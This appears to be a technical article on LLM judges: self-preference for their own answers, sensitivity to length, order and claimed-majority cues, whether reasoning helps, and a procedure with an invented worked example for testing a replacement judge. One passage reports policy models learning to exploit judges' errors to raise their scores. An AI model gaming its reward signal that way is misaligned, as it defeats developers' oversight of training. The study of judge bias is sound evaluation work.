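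The 0.5B judge has by far the highest gold-judgment score, but it behaves much like the coin-tossing judge in the example, picking the worse answer about 50% of the time whether or not it wrote that answer. The 32B judge picks its own worse answers much less often, but about half of its remaining tendency to do so depends on authorship. On factual questions, the part that depends on authorship rises with each step up in model size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 points at 72B.

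Part of this increase could come from the choice of comparison models. Most available models are weaker than a 72B judge, and their mistakes may be less convincing than its own. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, the average excess across mathematics, factual questions and code fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B. The standard errors were almost 4 points, so the 3.9-point excess is compatible with zero.

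A stricter check compared the judge's wrong answers only with other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. The excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, with standard errors of about 2.5. Because both answers share the conclusion, the judge's beliefs about it can't explain these differences. Something about the argument or wording of the judge's own answer must have made it more persuasive. The smaller judges had no positive excess on this check.

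### Familiar text and shared beliefs

A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, because it may favour any text that it finds predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word of a text. Models tend to assign lower perplexity to their own answers than to other models' answers, so a preference for low perplexity would look like self-preference.

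Wataoka and colleagues tested this on six open chatbots. As an answer's perplexity fell relative to its rival's, four of the six became more likely than people to pick it. For those four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. These are old models, and the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study. But the result suggests that some self-preference comes from defaulting to familiar text. The authorship control doesn't rule this out, since another model's wrong answer will usually be less familiar to the judge than its own.

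If judges prefer their own answers because of the wording, changing the wording should weaken that preference. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became less able to pick out their own answers, and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The synonyms could have weakened the preference by making the answers worse, so the researchers gave the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges' preferences changed much less. Human raters who compared 500 original and edited answers also found them equal in quality.

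Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, but harmful self-preference increased. With both answers in its own style, the judge seems to have relied on which conclusion it agreed with, which is the wrong one when its own answer is wrong.

A further test pitted the influence of a judge's earlier belief against that of its own wording. It paired the judge's original conclusion with reasoning written by the rival, and the rival's correct conclusion with reasoning written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct conclusion, so their own wording could outweigh their earlier belief. The two weaker judges became less accurate.

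Rewriting both answers in a new style is a compromise between these two approaches. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair to be more "attractive" or humorous. The attractive style lowered the gold-judgment score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the humorous style lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 8.4 to 5.9.

These experiments fit the earlier distinction between a default and a mistaken belief, since changing the wording seems to weaken only the first.

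### Answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to favour its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used this idea to test twenty models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Their measure is

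β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline, ρ₀, is the share in which it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both.

Eight models scored above zero, nine scored below and three were too close to zero to classify. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score (0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229). The researchers found no clear link between the score and the quality of a model's answers. Scores did not vary consistently with model size either. Gemma 3 27B (+0.152) scored slightly lower than Gemma 3 12B (+0.181), and scores for the three Llama models fell with size, from −0.001 at 3B to −0.151 at 70B.

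These scores depend on stability as well as self-preference. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so ρ₀ is about half the judge's order-swap agreement. If a judge has order-swap agreement c and picks its own answer in a share f of the pairs on which it is consistent, then β is approximately c(f − ½). With f at 80%, a judge with 90% agreement scores +0.27, while one with 30% agreement scores +0.09. The 3B Llama model had a baseline of 0.007, so it followed position on nearly every pair, and its score of almost zero doesn't show that it is neutral. Differences in stability could also explain part of the change with size among the Llama models.

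Yang, Hu and colleagues checked whether each judge could pick the better of two answers with clearly different scores. Seven of the twenty judges were right less than 80% of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 (55%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (51%), so their self-preference scores mean little. Of the other thirteen, six had self-preference scores above +0.08, four had scores below −0.08, and three were in between.

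The baseline is presented as a way to remove general preferences for style or length, but it can't fully do this. A preference for long answers cancels out of ρ₀ when averaged over both choices of designated answer, but it remains in ρ if the judge's own answers tend to be long. Such a judge would get a positive score even if it treated other models' long answers the same way.

The definition of equal quality is another source of error. The two scoring models had a rank correlation of only 0.658. If they overrate one model's answers, they will match those answers with better ones, and that model will appear biased against its own answers even if it judges fairly. Some of the nine negative scores may result from this.

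### Eight judges on medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The main measure for each answer is

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own judge

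Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means a judge places its own answer higher than the other judges do. All eight judges had positive values, with an average of +1.22 places. The table shows six of them, with average ranks calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Own-answer win rate | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from other judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
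| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 is the most self-preferring judge by raw win rate, but the other judges also rank its answers near the top, while they rank GPT-5.6 Sol's in the middle. Opus could therefore raise its own answers by only about one place. Its rank bias of +0.97 is close to that maximum, so the table can't show whether Opus has a weaker tendency than Sol to favor its own answers.

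Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.094 places on a subset of 200 questions. Leaving out the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Ansari and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to features of the answers, such as style or preferred kinds of evidence, rather than to explicit self-identification.

The same result could occur if a model favors the same content when answering and judging. For example, a model that favors one drug as the first treatment will recommend it, then give high ranks to answers that do the same. Any consistent opinion that the other judges don't share will count as self-preference under this measure, even if the opinion is correct. This may be one reason all eight values are positive, whereas the equal-quality test found more negative scores than positive ones. The two studies also tested different models on different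 subjects. Doctors' rankings would help settle which judges are right, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded physician review.

### Longer reasoning as a remedy

If a judge backs its own mistakes because it doesn't re-examine them, reasoning before the verdict might help. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that gave an immediate verdict, the same judges reasoning step by step, and related models trained to reason at length. On mathematics, the harmful rate for the 32B Qwen judges fell from 71.0% to 56.2% and then to 34.6%. On factual questions, it fell from 76.0% to 57.1% and then only slightly further, to 55.9%.

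In each case, the first step changes only how the judge reaches its verdict. The last step is confounded because the long-reasoning judges are different models, which judged different answers and had made different mistakes.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated that first step with their authorship control. On mathematics, step-by-step reasoning raised the excess for three of five judges, including Qwen2.5-7B (from 9.4 to 18.9 points). On factual questions, it lowered the excess for all five (from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B), but four of them became more likely to pick their own wrong answers. They seem to have become more willing to accept wrong answers in general, while favouring their own less. The runs with reasoning covered many more pairs, so these comparisons are rough.

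In the equal-quality study, asking judges to explain their reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly. Yang, Hu and colleagues used a more structured method. They had four judges with high scores choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges must have improved much less on average.

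Models trained to reason don't clearly do better on the gold-judgment score either. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three 32B models built on the same base, each judging its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model scored 2.6 points, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.8, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 0.6. With 500 prompts, the gap between the first two is only 11 verdicts. QwQ's low score can be explained by the consensus preferring its answers in 92.4% of pairs. Even if it had picked its own answer every time, it would have scored only 7.6 points.

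## Comparing judges with and without extended reasoning

The cleanest test of whether reasoning improves a judge is to run one model on the same pairs with the same prompt, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Some of the self-preference studies instead compared an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model. Such models also differ in training, so the reasoning or the training could explain the result.

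Even an on/off test has complications, because developers often recommend different sampling settings for the two modes, and a "high effort" setting may not produce much reasoning. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 18 two-option dilemmas, 40 times each at three effort levels. Of the 720 runs at each level, the model visibly reasoned in none at low or medium effort and 24 at high effort. Its choices were similar at all three levels, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because so few runs contained visible reasoning.

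Accuracy and order-swap agreement together show what reasoning changed. Let P be a judge's accuracy averaged over both orders and C its order-swap agreement. Since exactly one verdict is right whenever a swap changes the choice, a judge that must pick a winner is

- right in both orders on P − (1 − C)/2 of pairs
- wrong in both orders on (1 + C)/2 − P of pairs

Better judgment should raise the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders and lower the share judged incorrectly in both. A stronger default preference based on something like length could raise both shares.

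### Switching thinking on in Qwen3

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* comes close to the ideal design. It tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off, showing every pair in both orders. The sampling temperature differed slightly, at 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, from 79.1% to 89.7%. In a separate test on a sample of 1,000 items, its order-swap agreement rose from 83.4% to 91.3%.

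The last two columns of this table apply the formulas above to the published figures for the 4B model. They are estimates, because the accuracy and agreement figures come from different samples.

| Category | Accuracy, off → on | Order-swap agreement, off → on | Right in both orders, off → on | Wrong in both orders, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 92.7% → 93.7% | 2.5% → 1.5% |
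| Chat Hard | 60.1% → 78.8% | 72.8% → 80.0% | 46.5% → 68.8% | 26.3% → 11.2% |
| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 88.9% → 93.4% | 78.7% → 84.4% | 10.3% → 9.0% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% → 96.1% | 76.4% → 96.4% | 65.3% → 94.3% | 11.2% → 2.1% |

In the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories, the judge gave more correct verdicts with thinking and made fewer than half as many stable errors. This is the strongest evidence that reasoning can make a judge more consistent by making it more accurate. In Safety, the judge also became more consistent, but it made almost as many stable errors as before.

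Sharpening alone would not explain the gain from thinking. Combining three runs of the 4B model without thinking raised its average accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas thinking raised it by 10.5.

Extended reasoning helped the smallest model less on difficult material. With thinking on, the 0.6B model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning. On Chat Hard and Safety, its accuracy stayed below 50% with or without thinking.

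Other tests added sentences to the 4B judge's prompt to try to sway it. One sentence claimed that 90% of people preferred a particular answer, and another attributed an answer to ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert. Others mentioned a demographic group or an irrelevant hobby. In another test, a model made the wrong answer wordier.

| Cue | Average consistency, thinking off | Average consistency, thinking on |
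|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Wordier wrong answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Most of the extra consistency probably came from better verdicts, since accuracy rose sharply on the same benchmark. The one clear exception was Chat Hard, where naming an answer's author affected the judge slightly more with thinking on, and its consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

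### Tasks where reasoning helps less

In the Safety category, specialised rubrics worked better than thinking for the two larger models. The rubrics specified what a correct refusal contains, and penalised hedging and needless refusals of safe requests. The 4B model scored 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 84.5% and 71.7%. The 0.6B model did badly either way (44.0% with a rubric and 48.1% with thinking).

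A likely reason is that the judge lacked the policy it was supposed to apply. Reasoning can help a judge check a calculation, but it can't reliably recover a rule the developer never wrote down. If a principle is vague, a judge may also reason carefully from an interpretation the developer didn't intend.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar on/off comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 as well as RewardBench. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped only a little and sometimes hurt. The larger models, which were already more accurate without reasoning, gained less from it.

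Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. On the Moon question, for instance, a judge might check the claim about the Apollo crews and then weigh how well each answer covers the dynasties.

Reasoning added correct verdicts in mathematics and coding but replaced some correct verdicts with wrong ones elsewhere. The comparison covers only accuracy and compute, so it doesn't show whether the judge would repeat those new errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend using reasoning selectively, and trained a router to decide which pairs justify the extra compute.

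### More reasoning effort

Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a judge on SAGE at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The judge was more consistent at high effort than at low, but they describe the improvement as minor. They measured only consistency in this test, so the extra consistent verdicts could be correct ones, repeated errors or a mixture.

In another SAGE experiment, judges were told to give a verdict without first writing their usual explanation. This made most of them less consistent on the easy version of SAGE. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B's consistency score got 52% worse, while some of the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

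More reasoning effort doesn't always reduce bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests judges that score single answers by choosing from a list of scores, and measures how strongly a score's position in the list affects the choice. On a set of stories, the chi-squared statistic for this effect in the smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. Extra effort also did not reliably bring the judges' scores closer to human scores.

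Accuracy at marking single answers often levels off early as well. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, and hardly changed at higher effort. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.713 at minimal effort to 0.782 at medium and levelled off there. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, and recovered only at medium and high.

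In the broadest test of recent judges, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) ran ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at low and medium effort. The models judged whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each of 600 very difficult questions correctly. Effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency, which is the share of a judge's errors where it accepted a wrong answer.

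But the test left little room for reasoning to help. The judges received the correct answer to every question and only had to compare it with Gemini's, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. The labels also came mostly from the judges themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models, two effort levels and three prompts into 60 judges. When at least 90% of these agreed, as they did on 553 of the 600 items, their majority verdict became the label.

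On 429 of those items, all 60 judges gave the same verdict, so effort made no difference and the measured accuracy was 100% by definition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff show that low effort is enough for an easy matching task, but this is weak evidence about how much effort judges need to compare two answers without a key.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five recent models with thinking on and off. Thinking made moral verdicts more consistent across demographic groups in three of the models and less consistent in none. Overall agreement between the models hardly changed. The verdicts had no correctness labels, so it's unclear whether thinking improved the models' moral judgment or only made them apply the same habits more consistently. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

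### How reasoning narrows a judge's scores

A judge's final verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined the probabilities behind the verdicts of GPT-4o and three smaller models. Each judge either gave its verdict immediately or wrote a brief explanation first. It scored the two answers separately on a scale of 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one.

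The researchers extracted verdicts in two ways, as the most probable option and as the mean of all options weighted by their probabilities.

Having the judge explain before giving its verdict narrowed the spread in every case where the study reported it. When GPT-4o was asked to pick the better answer on RewardBench, explaining first reduced the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the judge almost certain of every verdict. Bai and colleagues saw the same effect in 2022.

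The extra certainty often came with lower accuracy. With the mean score, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons across both ways of scoring. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B scored the answers separately, it was right on 79.3% of RewardBench pairs without explanations and 72.7% with them. The gap was smaller with only the most likely score (72.2% without explanations and 69.6% with them).

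A judge's uncertainty about which answer is better disappears as it writes out its reasoning. Suppose, for simplicity, that a judge could reason about a pair of answers in ten equally likely ways, six favouring answer A and four favouring answer B.

1. Before the judge writes anything, all ten lines of reasoning are possible, so the probability of A is about 60%.
2. The judge writes an opening sentence, such as "Answer A is more thorough." Most of the lines that favour B are now unlikely to follow.
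3. The model predicts each new sentence from the text so far, so the rest of the explanation tends to develop the same point.
4. By the time the judge reaches its verdict, the text already implies a winner, and the probability of A is perhaps 99%.

The 40% chance of B no longer appears in the judge's final probabilities, even though the judge has seen no new evidence. A developer could recover it by sampling many explanations and counting the verdicts. With a single run, a close comparison looks the same as an obvious one. If the judge also picks the most likely token at every step, it will tend to write the same explanation each time and reach the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

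Losing this uncertainty matters most when scores are close. Suppose the judge gives A a score of 7 with 60% probability and 8 with 40%, and gives B a 7 with 80% probability and a 6 with 20%. The mean scores are 7.4 and 6.8, so A wins. If an explanation makes the judge almost certain of a 7 for both, A and B tie. Even without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and comparing the means identified the better answer in 72% of those.

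Explanations usually helped when the judge compared the answers directly and named a winner. With the mean, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without, and Prometheus-2-7B's was 69.7% with and 48.8% without. GPT-4o was the exception, at 88.6% with an explanation and 90.5% without. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that smaller models need the explanation to benefit from having both answers, and that this benefit can outweigh the lost information.

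Explanations made the smaller preference judges more certain and more often correct. In the scoring tests, they mostly increased certainty and led to somewhat fewer correct verdicts. These explanations were brief and came from 2024 models. Current reasoning models can check a calculation or abandon a bad line of argument, which may be why thinking helped the Qwen3 judges so much more.

### Cues that still mislead reasoning judges

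Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with close relatives that don't reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 is related to DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's reasoning. In one test, they added a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer. These are the averages over four preference datasets:

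| Judge | Reasoning model | Accuracy before the claim | Accuracy after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 71% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 74% | 37% |
| R1-70B | Yes | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | No | 73% | 66% |

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives no extra protection against this cue. Their results are slightly more favorable to reasoning than this conclusion suggests, since both reasoning models lost less accuracy than related models without extended reasoning. But R1 did no better than chance when shown the claim, and GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, resisted the cue far better.

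R1's written reasoning suggests that it typically began with its own assessment, noticed the conflict with the majority, and then adjusted its criteria until they supported the majority's choice. More reasoning gave it more opportunity to justify the wrong verdict. On one dataset, adding five worked examples of how to ignore claims about the majority's choice raised R1's accuracy from 50% to 75%, so it was able to judge many of these pairs correctly.

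The researchers also found that reasoning models tend to favour the later answer. They suggest these models have learned to expect a conclusion after reasoning, and so treat the later answer as more considered. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers strengthened the preference.

But reasoning may not be the cause. R1 was right 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 81% when it came second, while V3, which doesn't use extended reasoning, was right 55% and 89% of the time. Wang, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that V3 shows the pattern too, and suggest that the DeepSeek models share some training data. In this pair, the reasoning model favored the second answer less and was more accurate on average.

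Results for false appeals to authority were mixed. On factual questions with ten options, attributing a wrong answer to an expert cut R1's average accuracy by 11 percentage points and V3's by 22. But R1-70B lost 20 points, while Llama 3.3 lost only 14. Starting accuracies in this study vary a lot for the same judge and dataset (V3's range from 54% to 70% on one dataset), so small differences mean little.

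JudgeBiasBench, from March 2026, tests more cues. The table gives reversal rates, the share of correct verdicts that a cue turns wrong. Zhou and colleagues count all of these four models except Kimi K2 as strong reasoning models.

| Judge | Accuracy before cues | Reversals, all cues | Length | Order | Claimed majority | "Wait" phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
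| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 25.4% | 22.6% | 8.7% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias. The overall rates hardly support this, because o4-mini and Kimi K2 are nearly equal. On individual cues, however, the reasoning judges were much less affected by order than Kimi K2 and somewhat less affected by a claimed majority. They reacted to the "wait" phrase about as much as Kimi K2 did, so that weakness doesn't seem specific to reasoning models.

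Longer answers reversed 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 22.5% of R1's, compared with 13.0% of Kimi K2's. A developer who tested only order swaps would rank R1 and o4-mini well ahead of Kimi K2 and miss that both were more easily swayed by length.

Reasoning judges started with more correct verdicts, but R1 and o4-mini also lost more of them. With reversals in both directions included, accuracy after the cues was about 82% for Claude, 79% for o4-mini and 78% for both R1 and Kimi K2. The four models differ in their training, so testing the same model with reasoning on and off, using the same cues, would be more convincing.

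Weaknesses like these matter more when a developer uses the judge's verdicts for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary judges' verdicts earned steadily higher scores from those judges, but their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge began to fall because they had learned to exploit the ordinary judges' errors. It reports substantially different results with reasoning judges.

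### Training a judge to ignore answer order

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, tried to remove one default directly. They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and logical reading questions.

1. The judge writes 32 critiques, each ending in a verdict. In 16 of them the better answer comes first, and in the other 16 it comes second.
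2. A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it names the better answer and 0 if it doesn't, with a smaller adjustment for correct formatting.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that order and with the average for all 32, divides each difference by the corresponding standard deviation, and adds the two results.
4. It then updates the judge to make critiques with positive totals more likely and those with negative totals less likely.

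Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 runs when the better answer comes first, but only 4 of 16 when it comes second. Ignoring the formatting reward, a correct verdict gets a total of about +1.6 in the first order and +2.7 in the second. Training therefore reinforces correct verdicts more strongly in the order where position has been misleading the judge. A judge that always picks the first answer can't get the full reward.

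The training made the judge more consistent. Xu and colleagues report order-swap agreement and strict accuracy on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which together give the number of stable errors. The table also includes a judge they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, treating the two orders of each pair as unrelated training examples.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed after swap | Accuracy averaged over orders |
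|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B | 172 | 69 | 109 | 64.7% |
| Ordinary training on both orders | 181 | 91 | 78 | 62.9% |
| J4R | 199 | 85 | 66 | 66.3% |

J4R changed its verdict when the responses were swapped on 43 fewer pairs than the original judge. It was right in both orders on 27 more pairs and wrong in both orders on 16 more. Strict accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points, but accuracy averaged over the two orders rose by only 1.6. Most of the gain in strict accuracy came from removing the position default rather than from better judgment.

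The ordinary training is a clearer warning against measuring improvement by agreement alone, or even by agreement and strict accuracy together. It raised order-swap agreement from 68.9% to 77.7% and strict accuracy by 2.6 points, but average accuracy fell and the number of stable errors rose by 22.

The result is similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues' harder benchmark. J4R's strict accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, while the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from about 31% to 35%. Its accuracy averaged over both orders rose from about 53% to 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

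Showing a judge each pair in both orders discourages it from defaulting to one position, because position no longer predicts the reward. Length can still predict it if the correct answers in the training data tend to be longer, since a judge can then earn rewards in both orders by picking the longer answer. Xu and colleagues tested J4R for order effects but not for other defaults.

The judge did get worse at some other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a benchmark of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions, although it rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. A developer who needs a judge for everyday chat might be better off with the original judge, even though it is less consistent.

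*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a judge both for being right and for reaching the same verdict when the answers are shown in either order. Only the reward for being right could discourage the judge from favoring longer answers by default.

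## A combined test for a new judge

J4R became more consistent, judged more pairs correctly in both orders and made more stable errors, all at the same time. A developer who is replacing a judge needs to see all of these changes together, and needs to see them separately for cue-aligned and cue-opposed pairs. The following procedure does this:

1. Choose the cues, and write down the main comparisons before running either judge. Length is a good choice if another model will train on the verdicts, because that model can easily learn to write longer answers.
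2. For each cue, collect equal numbers of cue-aligned and cue-opposed pairs, similar in topic and difficulty, with adjudicated labels.
3. Run the old and new judges on every pair, five times in each order, at the same temperature and without stored responses. Require them to name a winner.
4. Sort each pair by its ten verdicts. If at least nine pick the better answer, the pair is stable and right. If at least nine pick the worse answer, it is stable and wrong. Otherwise it is unstable.

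Under the nine-out-of-ten rule, a judge that guesses has about a 2% chance of looking stable on a pair, while one that is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance. With fewer runs, these two judges would be harder to tell apart. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts from the judge used in the Arena-Hard benchmark changed when rerun with nothing altered.

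Li and colleagues come closest to this procedure, since they separate stable correct verdicts from stable errors. But their padding always lengthens the wrong answer, so it can't reveal whether a judge defaults to short answers.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first check whether a judge's scores stay stable when its prompt is changed with typos, line breaks and synonyms, and compare the judge with human raters only if it passes. A judge that always decides by length could easily pass the first stage, while a more accurate judge that is sensitive to wording might never reach the second. Measuring stability and accuracy on the same pairs avoids this problem.

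### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose a developer tests two possible replacement judges, A and B, on 200 cue-aligned and 200 cue-opposed pairs, with length as the cue. The numbers are invented.

| Judge | Pairs | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Cue-aligned | 130 | 10 | 60 |
| Old | Cue-opposed | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| A | Cue-aligned | 180 | 5 | 15 |
| A | Cue-opposed | 165 | 15 | 20 |
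| B | Cue-aligned | 190 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Cue-opposed | 95 | 90 | 15 |

The share of stable pairs rises from 67.5% for the old judge to 91.3% for A and 94.3% for B, so B looks best on stability alone. B is also stable and right on more of the 400 pairs than the old judge, 285 compared with 220. If the judges are right half the time on unstable pairs, average accuracy is 71% for the old judge, 74% for B and 91% for A.

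The problem with Judge B appears only on the cue-opposed pairs, where its stable errors rise from 40 to 90 and its average accuracy falls from about 63% to 51%. Judge A makes fewer stable errors than the old judge on both kinds of pair, so it is better as well as more consistent.

In the logistic model, the old judge has a discernment of about 0.9 and a default of 0.4. A has a discernment of 2.3 and the same default. B has a discernment of 1.8, but its default is 1.7, nearly as large.

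B would still be more accurate than the old judge on any dataset in which more than about 40% of the pairs are cue-aligned. Many ordinary benchmarks are probably above that threshold, so B would score higher on them, although training a model on B's verdicts could lower the share of cue-aligned pairs.

### Following each pair from the old judge to the new one

The totals don't show which pairs changed. Here are two ways the old judge's 200 cue-opposed pairs could produce B's totals. Each cell gives B's stable and right, stable and wrong, and unstable results, in that order.

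| Old judge's result | Judge B, case 1 | Judge B, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right (90) | 80 / 5 / 5 | 45 / 40 / 5 |
| Stable and wrong (40) | 1 / 38 / 1 | 10 / 28 / 2 |
| Unstable (70) | 14 / 47 / 9 | 40 / 22 / 8 |
| Total (200) | 95 / 90 / 15 | 95 / 90 / 15 |

In case 1, B keeps most of the old judge's correct verdicts, and its new stable errors are mainly on pairs where the old judge's verdict varied between runs. The old judge's individual runs would show whether it already favoured the longer answer on those 47 pairs. If so, B has mostly made an existing tendency more consistent. In case 2, B is consistently wrong on 40 pairs that the old judge consistently got right. The developer should read those 40 pairs first, since they show which correct verdicts would be lost by switching to B.

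Averages have hidden changes like this in practice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models score machine learning research proposals. On average, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, and the difference could have been zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. No single correction to the scores could undo both changes.

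Some pairs will also move between categories by chance. To measure this, the developer can rerun the old judge's ten verdicts and build the same table comparing the old judge with itself. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6, 37% of the top-scoring proposals changed. Rerunning the same version changed about 25%, so the replacement accounted for only about 12 percentage points.

### Testing whether the difference is real

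Both judges see the same pairs, so the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs on which their results differ. Let b be the number of pairs on which only the old judge is stable and right, and c the number on which only the new judge is. If the judges are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either one, and

z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

will be between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A value outside that range corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Each pair counts once, however many times the judges ran on it, because repeated verdicts on one pair are not independent.

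For judge B on the cue-opposed pairs, b is 10 and c is 15 in case 1, so z is 1.0. In case 2, b is 45 and c is 50, so z is 0.5. Neither result is significant, so a developer who tested only strict accuracy would conclude that B was no worse than the old judge on these pairs.

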